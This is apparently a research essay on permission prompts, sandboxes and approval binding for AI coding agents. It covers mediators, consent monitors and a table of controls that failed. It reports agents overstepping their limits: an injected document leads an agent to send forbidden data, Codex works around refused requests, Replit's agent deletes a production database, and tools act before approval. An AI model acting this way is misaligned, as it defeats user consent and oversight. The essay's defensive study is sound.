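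*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a reviewing model for OpenAI's Codex approved 99.1% of requests to act outside the sandbox, in a sample of requests that users had already approved. Because the sample contained no requests that users had refused, it can't show how often users approve or refuse such requests.

| Published figure | Who gave the approvals | What the vendor measured |
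|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 93% | Claude Code users | Permission prompts accepted; no method given |
| Anthropic, 97% | Claude Code users | Permission prompts accepted; no method given |
| OpenAI, 99.1% | A reviewing model | Agreement with requests that OpenAI's own staff had approved in March 2026 |

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a developer who reads each one closely should approve 97. Judging how well people review requires knowing which requests they should have refused and whether they did. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but still takes the rate as a sign that many users click by reflex. Salerno and colleagues also cite the 93% as evidence of approval fatigue, but the rate alone doesn't establish that.

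Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes but only 3% of permission requests. Users therefore don't accept everything on the screen. But a developer may reject a safe plan because they prefer another design, so the gap doesn't show how many dangerous commands developers miss.

The approval rates also leave out every action for which the user has already turned off the prompt. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that allows some shell commands. Many of these rules allow anything run through a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers almost the same as allowing every command.

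Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of Codex users inside OpenAI had similar rules for Python. Such a rule can let a script like `setup.py` run without a prompt, so the approval rate does not count the user's lack of objection.

### A test with one dangerous command

Anthropic's strongest evidence is a controlled test, because every participant saw a command they should have refused. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to do coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the prompt did no damage because only its text had changed.

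Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier behind auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance did not fall as sessions grew longer.

This result is much worse than the survey answers suggest. A dangerous command in the middle of a coding task ought to be unexpected, and 63.6% of Salerno's respondents said they take more care with unexpected requests. The survey and the test involved different people, so neither result disproves the other. But the test measured what people did, so it is the better guide to whether a prompt will stop a harmful command.

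The testers had less reason to be careful than developers working on their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and none of their own files were at risk. Anthropic published the result to support making auto mode the default, and did not report how often the testers refused harmless commands.

The drop from 17% to 5% over a session would be good evidence of fatigue if the vendor chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the position was random. If it wasn't, the testers who had reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest from the start.

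Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems. The test doesn't contradict this advice, because a developer who knows a change is dangerous may read much more closely than a tester halfway through a routine task.

### What research on phones and browsers had found

Security researchers studied similar behaviour long before coding agents existed. In 2012 Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues examined whether Android users noticed and understood the permissions that apps requested. Yan cites their study as evidence that people may overlook or misunderstand permissions. In 2013 Devdatta Akhawe and Felt published a large field study of browser security warnings. Salerno and colleagues cite it among research showing that the way a warning is presented affects how people respond.

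Together, the two studies suggest that people often miss or misunderstand what a prompt means, but that its design can change what they do. Later research found that people pay less attention to a warning after seeing it repeatedly, which psychologists call habituation. A 2015 field study of Android users found that whether people accept a request depends on its context.

The 2026 studies are consistent with most of this. Salerno's interviewees described habituation, and Anthropic's testers seem to have shown it. The survey also found that 67.3% of respondents were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task. These results suggest that technical experience doesn't eliminate habituation.

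An Android permission covers a known resource, such as the user's contacts, and means much the same each time. A coding agent, by contrast, chooses its commands as it works, so the developer has to judge both what a command will do and whether the task calls for it. Lessons about the layout and timing of warnings probably still apply, but a clearer layout can't help if the prompt leaves out the information the developer needs to make that judgment.

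### Three explanations for a careless yes

Suppose a developer approves `python3 setup.py` and loses a folder of files. They may have pressed Enter without reading the prompt because it was the sixtieth that day. They may have read it but had no way to tell what the script contained. Or they may have known that a script can do anything but believed that the sandbox was on. The tool's log would show the same approval in all three cases, but the first calls for fewer prompts, the second for more information, and the third for an accurate account of what the sandbox protects.

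The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test is the best sign that the number of prompts matters. The test also suggests that fatigue isn't the whole explanation, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, before that session's prompts could have worn them down. They may have brought a habit of approving prompts from earlier work. Wang and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that letting sandboxed commands run without approval cut the number of prompts by 84%, but the figure doesn't show whether people read the remaining prompts more closely.

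Some prompts contain too little information for a developer to make the decision, however carefully they read. The prompt for `python3 setup.py` is one example, and individual cases like it are more useful here than approval rates. But better information isn't always enough. Yan's participants saw plain descriptions and still approved many actions they hadn't requested, and Anthropic's testers approved commands whose danger was visible in the text. Neither study compared clear and vague versions of the same prompt, so these results don't show how much clearer wording would help.

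In Salerno's survey, 82.2% of respondents were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 55.1% were more likely to do so when safeguards limited risky actions. Three interviewees said they pay less attention in such an environment. This is reasonable if the protection works, but the researchers didn't check whether participants' sandboxes were running or what they blocked. A developer who hadn't noticed that Claude Code's sandbox had failed to start would approve requests more freely without the protection they were relying on.

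People can also be wrong about what a refusal achieves. One of Salerno's interviewees refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped prompting and continued in another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach stayed within the limits they had tried to set.

The testers' refusals fell as the prompts added up, so the evidence can partly separate fatigue from the other explanations. It can also identify prompts that no reader could have answered well. It can't show how often users approve a prompt because they wrongly believe they are protected. Trębacz and colleagues write that users approve commands without understanding them because of "lack of expertise, reviewer fatigue, or both", but they measure neither and don't mention mistaken beliefs about the sandbox.

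Researchers could separate the effects of repeated prompts, command descriptions and sandboxing by showing developers the same risky command after either five prompts or fifty, with or without a description of its effects, and with the sandbox on or off. They would then ask each developer what they had expected the command to be able to reach. Approval logs don't record those expectations, so vendors will have to ask developers to find out whether the wording of their prompts misleads people.

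## Showing the real action and binding the approval to it

A developer can read a prompt closely and still approve the wrong thing. Anyone who trusted the file name in Claude Code's edit dialog would have made this mistake. The technical remedy is to have separate software describe the action and make each approval valid for that action only. Both ideas come from digital signatures, where engineers have worked on the same problem since the 1990s.

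### What You See Is What You Sign

A digital signature is a code that a computer calculates from a document and the signer's secret key. Anyone can use it to check that the document hasn't changed since it was signed, but it isn't evidence of what was on the signer's screen. If someone had tampered with the computer, it could display an invoice for €100 and sign one for €10,000, and the signature would still be valid. The property that rules this out is called What You See Is What You Sign (WYSIWYS).

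The security of a signature therefore depends on the computer as well as the cryptography, as Josang and Alfayyadh pointed out in *Robust WYSIWYS* (2008). They considered signing on a general-purpose computer untrustworthy in principle, because it is hard to establish that the machine is sound. Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues raise a more basic difficulty in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*. Signers never see the bits they sign, only one possible representation of them, so they always depend on the program that produces that representation.

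Under the European payment rules in *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication*, the payer must be shown the correct amount and payee, and the code that authorises the payment must be specific to both. If either changes, the code becomes invalid.

A system can bind an approval to a specific action without showing the user what that action is. *WYSIWYS Extensions to the Estonian ID Card Browser Signing Architecture*, a thesis, describes how Estonians sign documents online. The service provider sends a hash of the document, and the user signs it without being able to verify which document it came from. The signature is bound to one document, but the user has to trust the provider to send the hash of the right one.

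Hardware wallets, small devices that hold the keys to a person's cryptocurrency, have their own screens. Ledger's *The Importance of the Trusted Display and Secure Execution* describes a device in which a protected chip, the secure element, controls the display. The owner checks the payment on that display, so a compromised computer can't alter what they see.

A trustworthy screen is little use if it shows only a long string of code. Trezor, another manufacturer, calls approving such a string "blind signing" and says that people have lost a lot of money by doing it. Trezor and Ledger now translate many transactions into plain language. Ledger says its devices fall back to blind signing when they have no description of the program a transaction would use.

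### The four conditions of Consent Integrity

If hostile text influences a coding agent, the agent's summary of a command can mislead the person approving it. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, June 2026) adapts WYSIWYS to this situation under the name Consent Integrity. The design places a separate program, the mediator, between the agent and the computer. The mediator must meet four conditions for every action that could have serious consequences.

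The first is truthful rendering. The mediator must write the approval text from the action itself, never from the agent's account of it. It can also show the agent's description, as long as it labels it as untrusted.

Faithfulness, the second condition, concerns what the text must include. Weng lists six kinds of fact:

- where the action would send data over the network
- whether it would run code fetched from the network
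- whether it would read passwords or keys
- whether it would destroy anything irreversibly
- whether it would gain higher privileges
- whether it would write outside the project

A truthful prompt can still fail to show the real action, for example by showing only `python3 setup.py`. Claude Code's edit dialog also failed to show it, because it left out that the edit would write outside the project.

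Third, the prompt must reach the user over a trusted path, meaning the agent can't draw on the prompt's window, cover it or answer the prompt itself. A question in the agent's chat doesn't qualify, because a compromised agent controls what appears there.

The last condition, binding to execution, is that no other action may run under the approval. Cursor broke this condition by tying approval of an MCP server only to the server's name.

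No mediator can fully satisfy the second condition. A cryptocurrency payment has a few fields with known meanings, but a shell command can start any program on the machine, and no analyser can predict what every program will do. Weng gives compiled programs, which contain no readable source code, as the standard example.

Weng therefore also defines a weaker version, Consent Integrity relative to an analyser. The mediator must show every relevant fact that its analyser can reliably extract, and label anything the analyser can't classify as uninspectable or high-risk. The aim is to have no "silent approval bypasses", in which a risky action runs after the mediator has neither shown the risk nor flagged the action.

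This standard is more honest than a promise to explain everything, but less helpful. A developer who sees "uninspectable" is in much the same position as a wallet owner looking at a string of code. They know the tool can't verify the action, and they still have to decide whether to approve it.

### A setup script, from request to fingerprint

Suppose a developer asks an agent to prepare a billing program for use. The agent requests permission to run `python3 setup.py` and describes this as "Set up the project". The script is harmless. It creates a folder inside the project and copies a settings template, `billing.toml`, to the developer's home folder. Under Weng's design, the request would go through these steps:

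1. The mediator intercepts the command before it runs and strips out any padding or encoding. This command has none.
2. It recognises that Python is about to run a local file, so it opens `setup.py` and analyses the contents. The new folder needs no warning, but the template would go outside the project.
3. It writes the approval text and displays it where the agent can't interfere.
4. When the developer agrees, it stores a hash of the exact action with the answer.
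5. Just before anything runs, it calculates the hash again. If the two differ, it refuses.

The text in the third step might read:

> WRITES OUTSIDE THE PROJECT: billing.toml, in your home folder
>
> Actual command: python3 setup.py
>
> Agent's description (untrusted): Set up the project

If the script had only created the folder, the developer would have seen no prompt, because Weng's design interrupts people only for a listed danger or an uninspectable action. A script that assembled new code as it ran would probably be labeled uninspectable. The mediator also tracks where files come from. If the agent had downloaded `setup.py` earlier in the session, the prompt would warn that the command runs code from the network.

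The fifth step works only if the hash covers the script's contents as well as the command, because the command `python3 setup.py` stays the same when the file changes. OpenClaw, an agent that can run commands on its owner's computer, had this gap until March 2026. According to GitLab, its approvals covered the command that started a script but not the script's contents.

OpenClaw now comes close to the binding Weng describes. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals advanced*, an approval covers the exact command, the folder and the environment settings. OpenClaw also tries to record a snapshot of the script, and if the script changes before it runs, OpenClaw refuses to run it. The developers call this file check "best-effort" in *Exec approvals*. It covers only one file, so a second script that `setup.py` loads could probably still change unnoticed.

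If OpenClaw can't identify exactly one file, it denies the command even if the user would have approved it. The developers explain that doing otherwise would imply that the tool understands more than it does. This rule is stricter than Weng's label, but it excludes package scripts such as `npm test`, so a developer who wants an agent to run a project's tests has to use a sandbox or a standing permission instead.

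### What the prototype caught and how often it interrupted

Weng built a prototype of about 500 lines that analyses commands, writes the approval text and checks the hash. Weng tested it on two public collections that others had compiled. GTFOBins catalogues ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs, and Weng turned its entries into 1,330 risky commands. The other collection, tldr-pages, has 28,798 commands showing normal use of 6,503 tools.

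| Prototype's response | Risky commands | Ordinary commands |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that names a danger | 405 (30.5%) | about 2,560 (8.9%) |
| Prompt that labels the command uninspectable | 792 (59.5%) | about 25,050 (87.0%) |
| No prompt | 133 (10.0%) | about 1,180 (4.1%) |
| Total | 1,330 | 28,798 |

Weng gives only percentages for the ordinary commands, so those counts are calculated from them.

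The prototype flagged 1,197 of the 1,330 risky commands (90.0%), but it also interrupted 95.9% of ordinary commands. A prompt was therefore slightly more likely for an ordinary command than for a risky one, so a developer could not identify a risky command from the appearance of a prompt alone. Two-thirds of the risky commands it flagged got only the uninspectable label. The specific warnings were more informative because they were over three times as common among risky commands as among ordinary ones.

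A working developer would probably see fewer interruptions than the 95.9% figure suggests. The collection counts each example once, however often people type it, and it includes thousands of tools that few developers use. Some of the prompts were also justified, because ordinary commands can delete files or need special privileges. But even at a much lower rate, developers would still face the many prompts that studies of approval fatigue warn about.

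The trust list links the two headline figures. It names the programs whose commands may pass without a prompt if the analyser finds nothing wrong. The analyser labelled 83.4% of the ordinary commands uninspectable only because their programs were not on the list. Adding programs would remove many of those prompts. But all 133 risky commands that passed without a prompt used a program already on the list, and each addition gives risky commands another way to avoid one.

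If a text viewer is on the list, for example, the agent can open a project's instructions without a prompt, but any risky use of the viewer that the analyser misses will also run without one. If the viewer is off the list, no risky use of it can run without a prompt, but the developer has to approve each look at the instructions. With an empty list, silent passes would fall towards zero, but nearly every ordinary command would be uninspectable.

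The silent passes varied in seriousness. In 85 cases the command wrote to a temporary folder, and in 19 it wrote a project file that would matter only if a later command used it. Another eight were basic operations such as creating a folder. The remaining 21 used features of trusted programs that the analyser didn't recognise, which Weng regards as a real limit of the method.

Better analysis can reduce silent passes without a change to the list. When Weng extended the prototype to recognise commands nested inside other commands, more writes outside the project and more ways of reading passwords, silent passes fell from 15.0% to 10.0%, or from about 200 commands to 133. Weng doesn't report how many ordinary commands the earlier version interrupted, so it's unclear whether the change increased interruptions. Weng thinks avoiding the trade-off would probably require monitoring what programs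 do as they run. A sandbox is another option, since it limits the damage from a command that can't be inspected. OpenClaw's developers recommend one for commands their tool can't tie to a single file.

### The parts Weng assumed

The prototype doesn't intercept a real agent's commands. Weng assumed that every consequential action would pass through the mediator and that prompts would reach the user over a trusted path, and tested only the parts in between. Both assumptions are hard to meet. For example, a mediator that intercepted only the agent's shell commands would miss anything a project's MCP server did.

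Weng also tested the prototype on 22 deceptive requests written for the study. It explained 17 and labelled the other five uninspectable. In a separate test, it refused all three attempts to swap an action after approval. Weng warns against relying on these perfect scores because the same person wrote the program and the tests. An earlier version had also let nothing through on its own test set, but it missed common abuses of trusted programs.

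Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill built a version of the missing trusted path, which they describe in *Approve What, Exactly?* (October 2026). Their gateway runs on a separate computer. The agent sends it a request, such as an email to send, and the gateway writes an approval card from the request's actual contents. The user reads the card on a phone, which signs a hash of the request. The gateway then carries out its own stored copy, so nothing the agent sends afterwards can change the action.

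The researchers asked 15 language models to act as approvers. The models caught 30% of the attacks when they read descriptions written by a compromised agent, and 98% when they read the gateway's cards. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks. The researchers attribute most of these refusals to placeholder text in the test material. The cards contained the information needed to refuse, but no people took part, so the study doesn't show whether a busy developer would use it.

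In these tests, the improvement came from having trusted software write the prompt's text. Using a phone added no measurable benefit over a trusted prompt on the agent's own computer. This is encouraging for coding tools, whose users probably wouldn't want to pick up a phone for every command. A second device should still help if an attacker controls the whole computer, including the prompt window.

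The gateway was less effective against repeated requests. When an agent kept asking, a simulated human approver eventually agreed in 45% to 60% of trials. The cards also describe some actions better than others. A list of recipients and the message text describe an email almost completely, but the arguments of `python3 setup.py` show very little about the script.

Kodathala and colleagues also checked whether the frameworks developers use to build agents bind approvals to actions. They could measure this for eight approval mechanisms. Three bound the approval properly, one did so partly, and four allowed the action to change after approval. The researchers didn't test Claude Code, Codex CLI or Cursor.

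### Approving what several steps add up to

Even when a prompt shows an action accurately and the approval covers only that action, the user may not see that it completes a forbidden series of steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, November 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a document lead the agent to fill a file called `report.csv` with the detailed invoice rows, and the agent then asks permission to send it to the auditor. The user has approved that recipient, and the file name looks routine. The request breaks the user's rule only because of how the agent made the file several steps earlier.

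Their remedy, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, is an approval screen backed by a monitor. The monitor records each action the agent takes, without relying on the agent's own account, and tracks which data each file came from. When the agent writes `report.csv` after reading the invoice rows, the monitor marks the rows as one of the file's sources, whether or not the agent copied all of them. It then checks the proposed action against the user's original instruction and returns "allowed", "violation", or, if the record is incomplete, "unknown".

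The screen shows the user's instruction in their own words, followed by the file's history and the exact pending action. A short statement just above the buttons connects them. In the invoice example, it begins "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and then says that the pending action would send that file to the auditor. The user can open the recorded events behind the statement. The screen doesn't show the monitor's verdict, so the user still has to judge whether the action breaks the rule.

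To test the screen, the researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four designs. Each person made 12 decisions about email, documents or purchasing, 960 in total. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. The first design gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third added the user's instruction and a full log in time order. The fourth, the ledger, contained the same facts as the log but organised them around the consequence of the action.

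| Design | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, instruction and log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 seconds |
| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 seconds |

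Unlike Yan and Anthropic, Hossain and colleagues varied how much information people saw, and showing more seems to have helped a good deal. Participants who saw the ledger approved 37 fewer forbidden requests than those who saw the short description. Adding facts accounts for 27 of the 37, and organising those facts accounts for the other 10.

The benefit of organising the facts is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, the researchers estimate that the ledger lowered forbidden approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. Their 95% credible interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the true effect could be zero. They hadn't registered their analysis in advance. But participants decided about five seconds faster with the ledger than with the log.

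Even with the best design, volunteers approved almost a quarter of the forbidden requests and took twice as long per decision as they did with the short description. Someone who answers 60 prompts a day would spend about 33 minutes on them instead of 16. The volunteers also knew their only task was to review requests, and half of the requests were bad. A developer who sees a bad request once a month might not read the statement at all.

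The ledger gave no advantage over the log when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such requests with each. The researchers suspect that one sentence is too short to explain a consequence that passes through several files. They propose a small diagram or a step-by-step account.

In the study, the researchers supplied correct statements, but a real monitor has to find the violations first. In a separate test, their monitor detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It also raised false alarms on five of 120 legitimate actions.

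The same monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. In runs with hidden hostile instructions, an agent based on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, carried out forbidden actions in 52 of 120 runs without the block and 6 of 120 with it. The number of legitimate tasks it completed fell from 104 to 100. A second small model gave similar results. For violations a program can detect, blocking prevented far more harm than the better screen did, but the two tests used different cases and aren't directly comparable.

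All of this depends on a complete record. When the researchers withheld part of it, the monitor's detection of multi-step violations fell from 86.2% to 63.8%, and blocking every "unknown" result reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed to 76.7%. Coding agents would make such gaps common, because a single script can read and write dozens of files while the monitor receives only one command. Hossain and colleagues suggest passing unknown cases to the user with an explanation of what is missing. That would let legitimate work continue, but it would also add more prompts like Weng's "uninspectable" ones.

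## What the cases share and how to write an accurate prompt

No single technical fix covers all the documented failures, because they occurred in different parts of these products. Generating approval text from the action itself could have put the right file name in Claude Code's edit dialog, but it couldn't have corrected AWS's promise of "complete isolation", which appeared in a manual.

The table compares twelve of them. Its fourth column shows where the stated and delivered protection parted:

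- scope: how much the permission let a program reach
- object: which file the action changed
- timing: when the control took effect, or how long an answer lasted
- coverage: which situations or routes the control applied to
- purpose: which use of the data the control governed
- who decides: whether a person or the software gave the approval

| Control | Stated protection | Delivered protection | Where they parted | What the vendor changed |
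|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code trust dialog, version 2.1 | A yes lets Claude Code use files in the folder | A yes also started programs that could reach the whole machine | Scope | Neither words nor software, in reply to the report |
| Claude Code trust dialog before 1.0.111 | Nothing from the project starts before the answer | MCP servers started while the question was open | Timing | Software |
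| Saved folder trust in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI | The answer covers the project the user saw | The answer also covered later changes | Timing | Neither, apart from Codex's review of hooks |
| Gemini CLI, headless runs | Project settings load only in trusted folders | Every folder counted as trusted | Coverage | Software |
| Edit dialog in Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity | The edit changes the named file | The edit changed the file a link led to | Object | Software in Cursor and Antigravity; a warning in Claude Code |
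| Windsurf's Accept and Reject buttons | The file stays as it is until the user accepts | The agent had already changed it | Timing | Neither by July 2026 |
| AWS Sandbox mode | No access to outside networks | Name lookups reached outside servers | Coverage | Words, then software |
| Claude Code, empty allow-list | No network access | No restriction | Coverage | Software |
| Codex cloud, internet "Off" | No internet access | None for the agent, full access for setup scripts | Coverage | No change known |
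| Claude chat, "Package managers only" | Access to package sites | Access to Anthropic's API as well | Scope | No change known |
| Grok Build, "Improve the model" off | Arguably, no collection of files the agent doesn't need | Whole-project uploads continued | Purpose | Software and words |
| Claude chatbot, "Needs approval" | A person approves the action | The software created a draft without asking | Who decides | No change known |

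These cases are not a random sample, so the table can't show how common each kind of gap is. In many of them, the wording was accurate in ordinary use. Claude Code's allow-list worked if it had at least one entry. Cursor's dialog named the right file unless that file was a link, and AWS's Sandbox mode blocked direct connections. Anyone who tested only the usual case would have concluded that the control worked.

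### Coding errors, deliberate designs and vague labels

Anthropic's documentation described how the company wanted the setting to work, but Claude Code treated an empty list as permission for everything. Anthropic needed to change the code to match the documentation and tell people who had relied on the setting that it hadn't worked.

OpenAI lets Codex's setup scripts use the internet because many projects couldn't install their packages otherwise. There is no coding error to fix, so OpenAI must either mention the setup stage on the label or change the design.

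xAI's "Improve the model" was vague, but renaming the switch could only be part of the remedy, because users also needed to know about the upload.

AWS's Sandbox mode is harder to classify because AWS first released a fix for the name lookups and later called them intended. The severity was hardly in dispute, as BeyondTrust's (2026) timeline lists an initial score of 8.1 out of 10 and a final AWS score of 7.5.

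"Working as intended" is never a sufficient answer to a report about misleading wording, because a description can be false even when the engineers made no mistake. If AWS meant outside lookups to work, "complete isolation" was wrong from the day AWS published it.

A vendor can decide whether to change the label or the software by writing an accurate label and considering whether people who rely on the control would still choose it. Most Codex users would probably accept "Setup scripts can use the internet", so correcting the label is enough for Codex. A company with confidential spreadsheets would be unlikely to accept "Code can send data to outside servers through name lookups", so AWS had to change the software.

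### Whether a yes makes the user responsible

Anthropic gave much the same answer to Utevsky's report on the trust dialog and Wiz's report on the edit dialog. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The tool asked the user.
2. The user said yes.
3. The user is therefore responsible for the outcome.

The first premise is true of both dialogs, but it fails in other cases. Augment changed a file without asking, and Claude Code once started MCP servers before the user could answer. In a headless run, there may be nobody to ask. Utevsky points out that the trust dialog is the only point of consent in Anthropic's threat model, so a build server that never shows the dialog has no point of consent. Whoever set up the job chose the repository, which Anthropic could call consent in advance, but that person couldn't have considered a pull request that a stranger sent months later.

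The second premise depends on what the user agreed to, and it is false for this dialog. In Wiz's test of Claude Code, the developer approved an edit to `project_settings.json`, but the edit changed a different file, which the developer was never asked about.

The trust dialog is harder to judge. Anthropic can argue that the user agreed to trust the folder, including the settings in it, and that no prompt could list everything that might follow. A project's test can call a script, the script can load a package, and the package can do anything the developer's account allows. A dialog describing all this would be very long and still incomplete.

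This is the vendors' best argument, and it is correct about consequences, but a prompt can describe the limits of a permission without predicting everything that might follow. "This program can read any file you can" is short and remains true whatever the program does. Anthropic's dialog before version 2.1 had room for such a warning.

The repository could also supply some of the approvals. A project's own settings could approve its MCP servers, which removed the second prompt. Anthropic doesn't generally let project settings give approval on the user's behalf. Utevsky lists four settings that Claude Code did not accept from a project, including one that skips the warning about bypass mode.

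But if the prompt was accurate and a person agreed to it, vendors can argue that developers should vet the code they run. Developers run strangers' code every day, and the maker of a coding agent can't inspect it all for them. Utevsky himself advises people to read a project's settings and its list of MCP servers before they start the tool. A developer who ignores a clear warning and starts a harmful program shares responsibility with the attacker who wrote it.

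Vetting has limits too. AWS's Code Interpreter comes with more than 270 third-party packages, according to BeyondTrust, and hardly any customer could read them all. People use sandboxes because they can't check everything, so a sandbox vendor can't fairly blame them for failing to. A developer may also open a project in a coding agent to find out whether the project is safe.

After AWS said its sandbox was behaving as intended, Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told Infosecurity Magazine that organisations had to adapt. The advice was sensible because customers were exposed whoever was at fault, but that doesn't mean the exposure was their responsibility.

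Anthropic's argument works if its premises are stricter. The tool must ask before it acts, describe accurately what the action does and what it can affect, get the answer from a person, and then run only what that person approved. The last condition is part of Consent Integrity. A user who says yes under these conditions has accepted a known risk and can fairly be held responsible for much of the outcome.

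### How existing products ask

Wang and colleagues provide the broadest comparison of approval designs. Their survey covers 59 academic papers and 26 security plugins as well as the 21 products.

At the time of the survey, the tools' permission prompts differed widely in what they showed. ChatGPT's prompts for outside services gave almost no context. Claude Code showed the text of a command, and Gemini CLI explained the risk when the agent needed wider permissions. Cursor's administrator controls and GitHub Copilot's agent mode showed a summary that the user could expand.

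Most products let the user say yes, say no, or save the answer for future prompts. Fewer offer anything between yes and no. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets the user edit an action before approving it, and Cursor's administrator settings can require an extra confirmation step.

Saved answers usually add permissions without removing any, which Wang and colleagues call "scope creep". They found no product that shows how much a user's permissions have grown during a session. They write that only two products, Cursor and OpenClaw, let users narrow a permission, but note in their appendix that users can also do this by editing Claude Code's settings. Narrowing a permission is therefore possible in several products but rarely easy.

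The survey relies on public documentation, so it describes the designs vendors say they use and doesn't test whether the prompts are accurate. One researcher classified most of the material, and another spot-checked it. Wang and colleagues rank Claude Code's preview of a file edit among the most informative designs, but in Wiz's test that dialog showed the name of the wrong file.

### Eight rules for accurate controls

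Long before coding agents existed, Yee (2002) argued in *User Interaction Design for Secure Systems* that people should be able to see the effect of a security decision before they make it, and that the easiest way to do a task should also be the safest. The twelve cases suggest eight more specific rules.

The software should generate a prompt's text from the rule it will enforce. If Claude Code had used the resolved path for both the text of its edit dialog and the permission check, the user would have seen the real destination. A settings page can do the same by reading the configuration that opens and closes the network connection.

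A prompt should name what will start and what it can access. It should also show the commands, because the repository's author chooses the names in a list like Gemini CLI's. A long command can still hide the important part. Utevsky mentions an attack called DeepJack, in which the command in Cursor's dialog for installing an MCP server scrolled out of view before the user approved it. The vendor should therefore begin the prompt with its own sentence about what the program can access, so that text from the project can't push it out of view.

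The default answer to a request for broad permission should be no. Claude Code already worked this way for bypass mode, but none of the four tools Utevsky compared defaulted to no for MCP servers. Wang and colleagues attribute every public incident in their collection to products that allow everything by default, including the deletion of a production database by Replit's coding agent in July 2025. Elsewhere they trace that deletion to a sandbox with overly broad access, so it also supports narrower permissions. Only broad permissions should default to no, because users who had to change the answer for every small edit would soon do that automatically as well.

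Any exception should appear beside the switch it limits, because that is where people choose the setting. Codex's "Off" needed a note about setup scripts, and AWS's Sandbox mode needed one about S3. Under "Improve the model", xAI could have written "This does not stop project uploads." A manual can give the details.

An empty list should mean that nothing is allowed. If the tool can't read a list, it should also deny access and report the error. Claude Code broke the first rule with its empty allow-list, and its headless runs still break the second when they skip a damaged settings file. Michael and Roesner include failing closed among the long-established principles of permission systems. Failing closed means a typing error may stop a nightly job, but the job's owner will notice that sooner than a missing restriction. If the user has never created a list, the vendor can choose a default,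 provided the screen shows it.

The tool should ask again after any change that affects which program starts, what it can reach or who approves its actions. For example, it should ask when an old MCP server name runs a new command, but not when someone corrects a spelling in the project's instructions. Users also need a way to see and withdraw their earlier answers to prompts, which Claude Cowork lacked for reopened sessions. Michael and Roesner cite a review of 18 web agents in which Zhang and Wang found that options for withdrawing access were sometimes missing or deceptive.

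If a model makes the decision, the tool should tell the user. Claude's "Needs approval" setting didn't do this, whereas Codex had a separate switch for automatic review. Wang and colleagues explain that an invisible check can be a problem even when it works well, because users can't judge how far to rely on it or tell why it blocks legitimate work.

Vendors should check that the wording is accurate whenever they test the code. For each promise, an automated test can attempt what the vendor says the control prevents. It might try to open a website while the allow-list is empty, look up an external hostname in Sandbox mode, or check whether a file has changed before the user presses Accept. These tests need to include links, empty lists and headless runs, because several of the documented controls failed only in those cases.

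A vendor has to test whether people understand a prompt. It could show developers the prompt, ask what the program will be able to reach, and rewrite the text if many get it wrong. Doing this for version 2.1 of Claude Code's trust dialog might have revealed what developers misunderstood without the MCP warning. *Aligning Security and Usability* (Yee, 2004) recommends considering security and usability together throughout design, since security is hard to add to a nearly finished product.

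### A trust prompt and an internet label, rewritten

Suppose a developer downloads a billing project that lists one MCP server, called "formatter", and has no hooks or pre-approved commands. Version 2.1 of Claude Code's dialog wouldn't mention the server. A more accurate prompt might read:

> This project will start 1 program on your computer if you allow it.
>
> The program can read and change any file you can, and use the internet. Claude Code's sandbox doesn't limit it.
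>
> Command: node tools/format.js
>
> Name given by the project: formatter
>
> - Open the project without this program (selected)
> - Open the project and start the program
> - Exit

The developer can now have the agent read the code without running the project's own program. The command doesn't show what is inside `format.js`, but the sentence about reach states the most the script could do.

For this prompt to be accurate, Claude Code's behavior would have to change along with the wording. It would have to ignore any approval in the project's own settings and keep the server off when the developer chose the first answer. It would also have to ask again if the command or the script changed. If the project had hooks or pre-approved commands, the prompt would have to mention them, and choosing the first answer would have to keep them off too.

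The label for Codex's internet switch is easier to correct. In place of the single word "Off", the settings page could show:

> **Internet access**
>
> Setup scripts, before the agent starts: any address
>
> Agent, while it works: none

The two stages have different access, so each gets its own line in the label. If OpenAI later limited setup scripts to package sites, the software could update the first line from the new rule. A test script could try to open a website in each stage and check the results against the label.

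A similar label for Claude Code's sandbox would need exceptions for addresses the user approves, the tool that fetches web pages, and MCP servers. Someone who wants the whole session offline would probably find that label hard to use. Anthropic could serve that person better with one switch that cuts off all three, leaving only the connection to the model.

### Whether people would read a longer prompt

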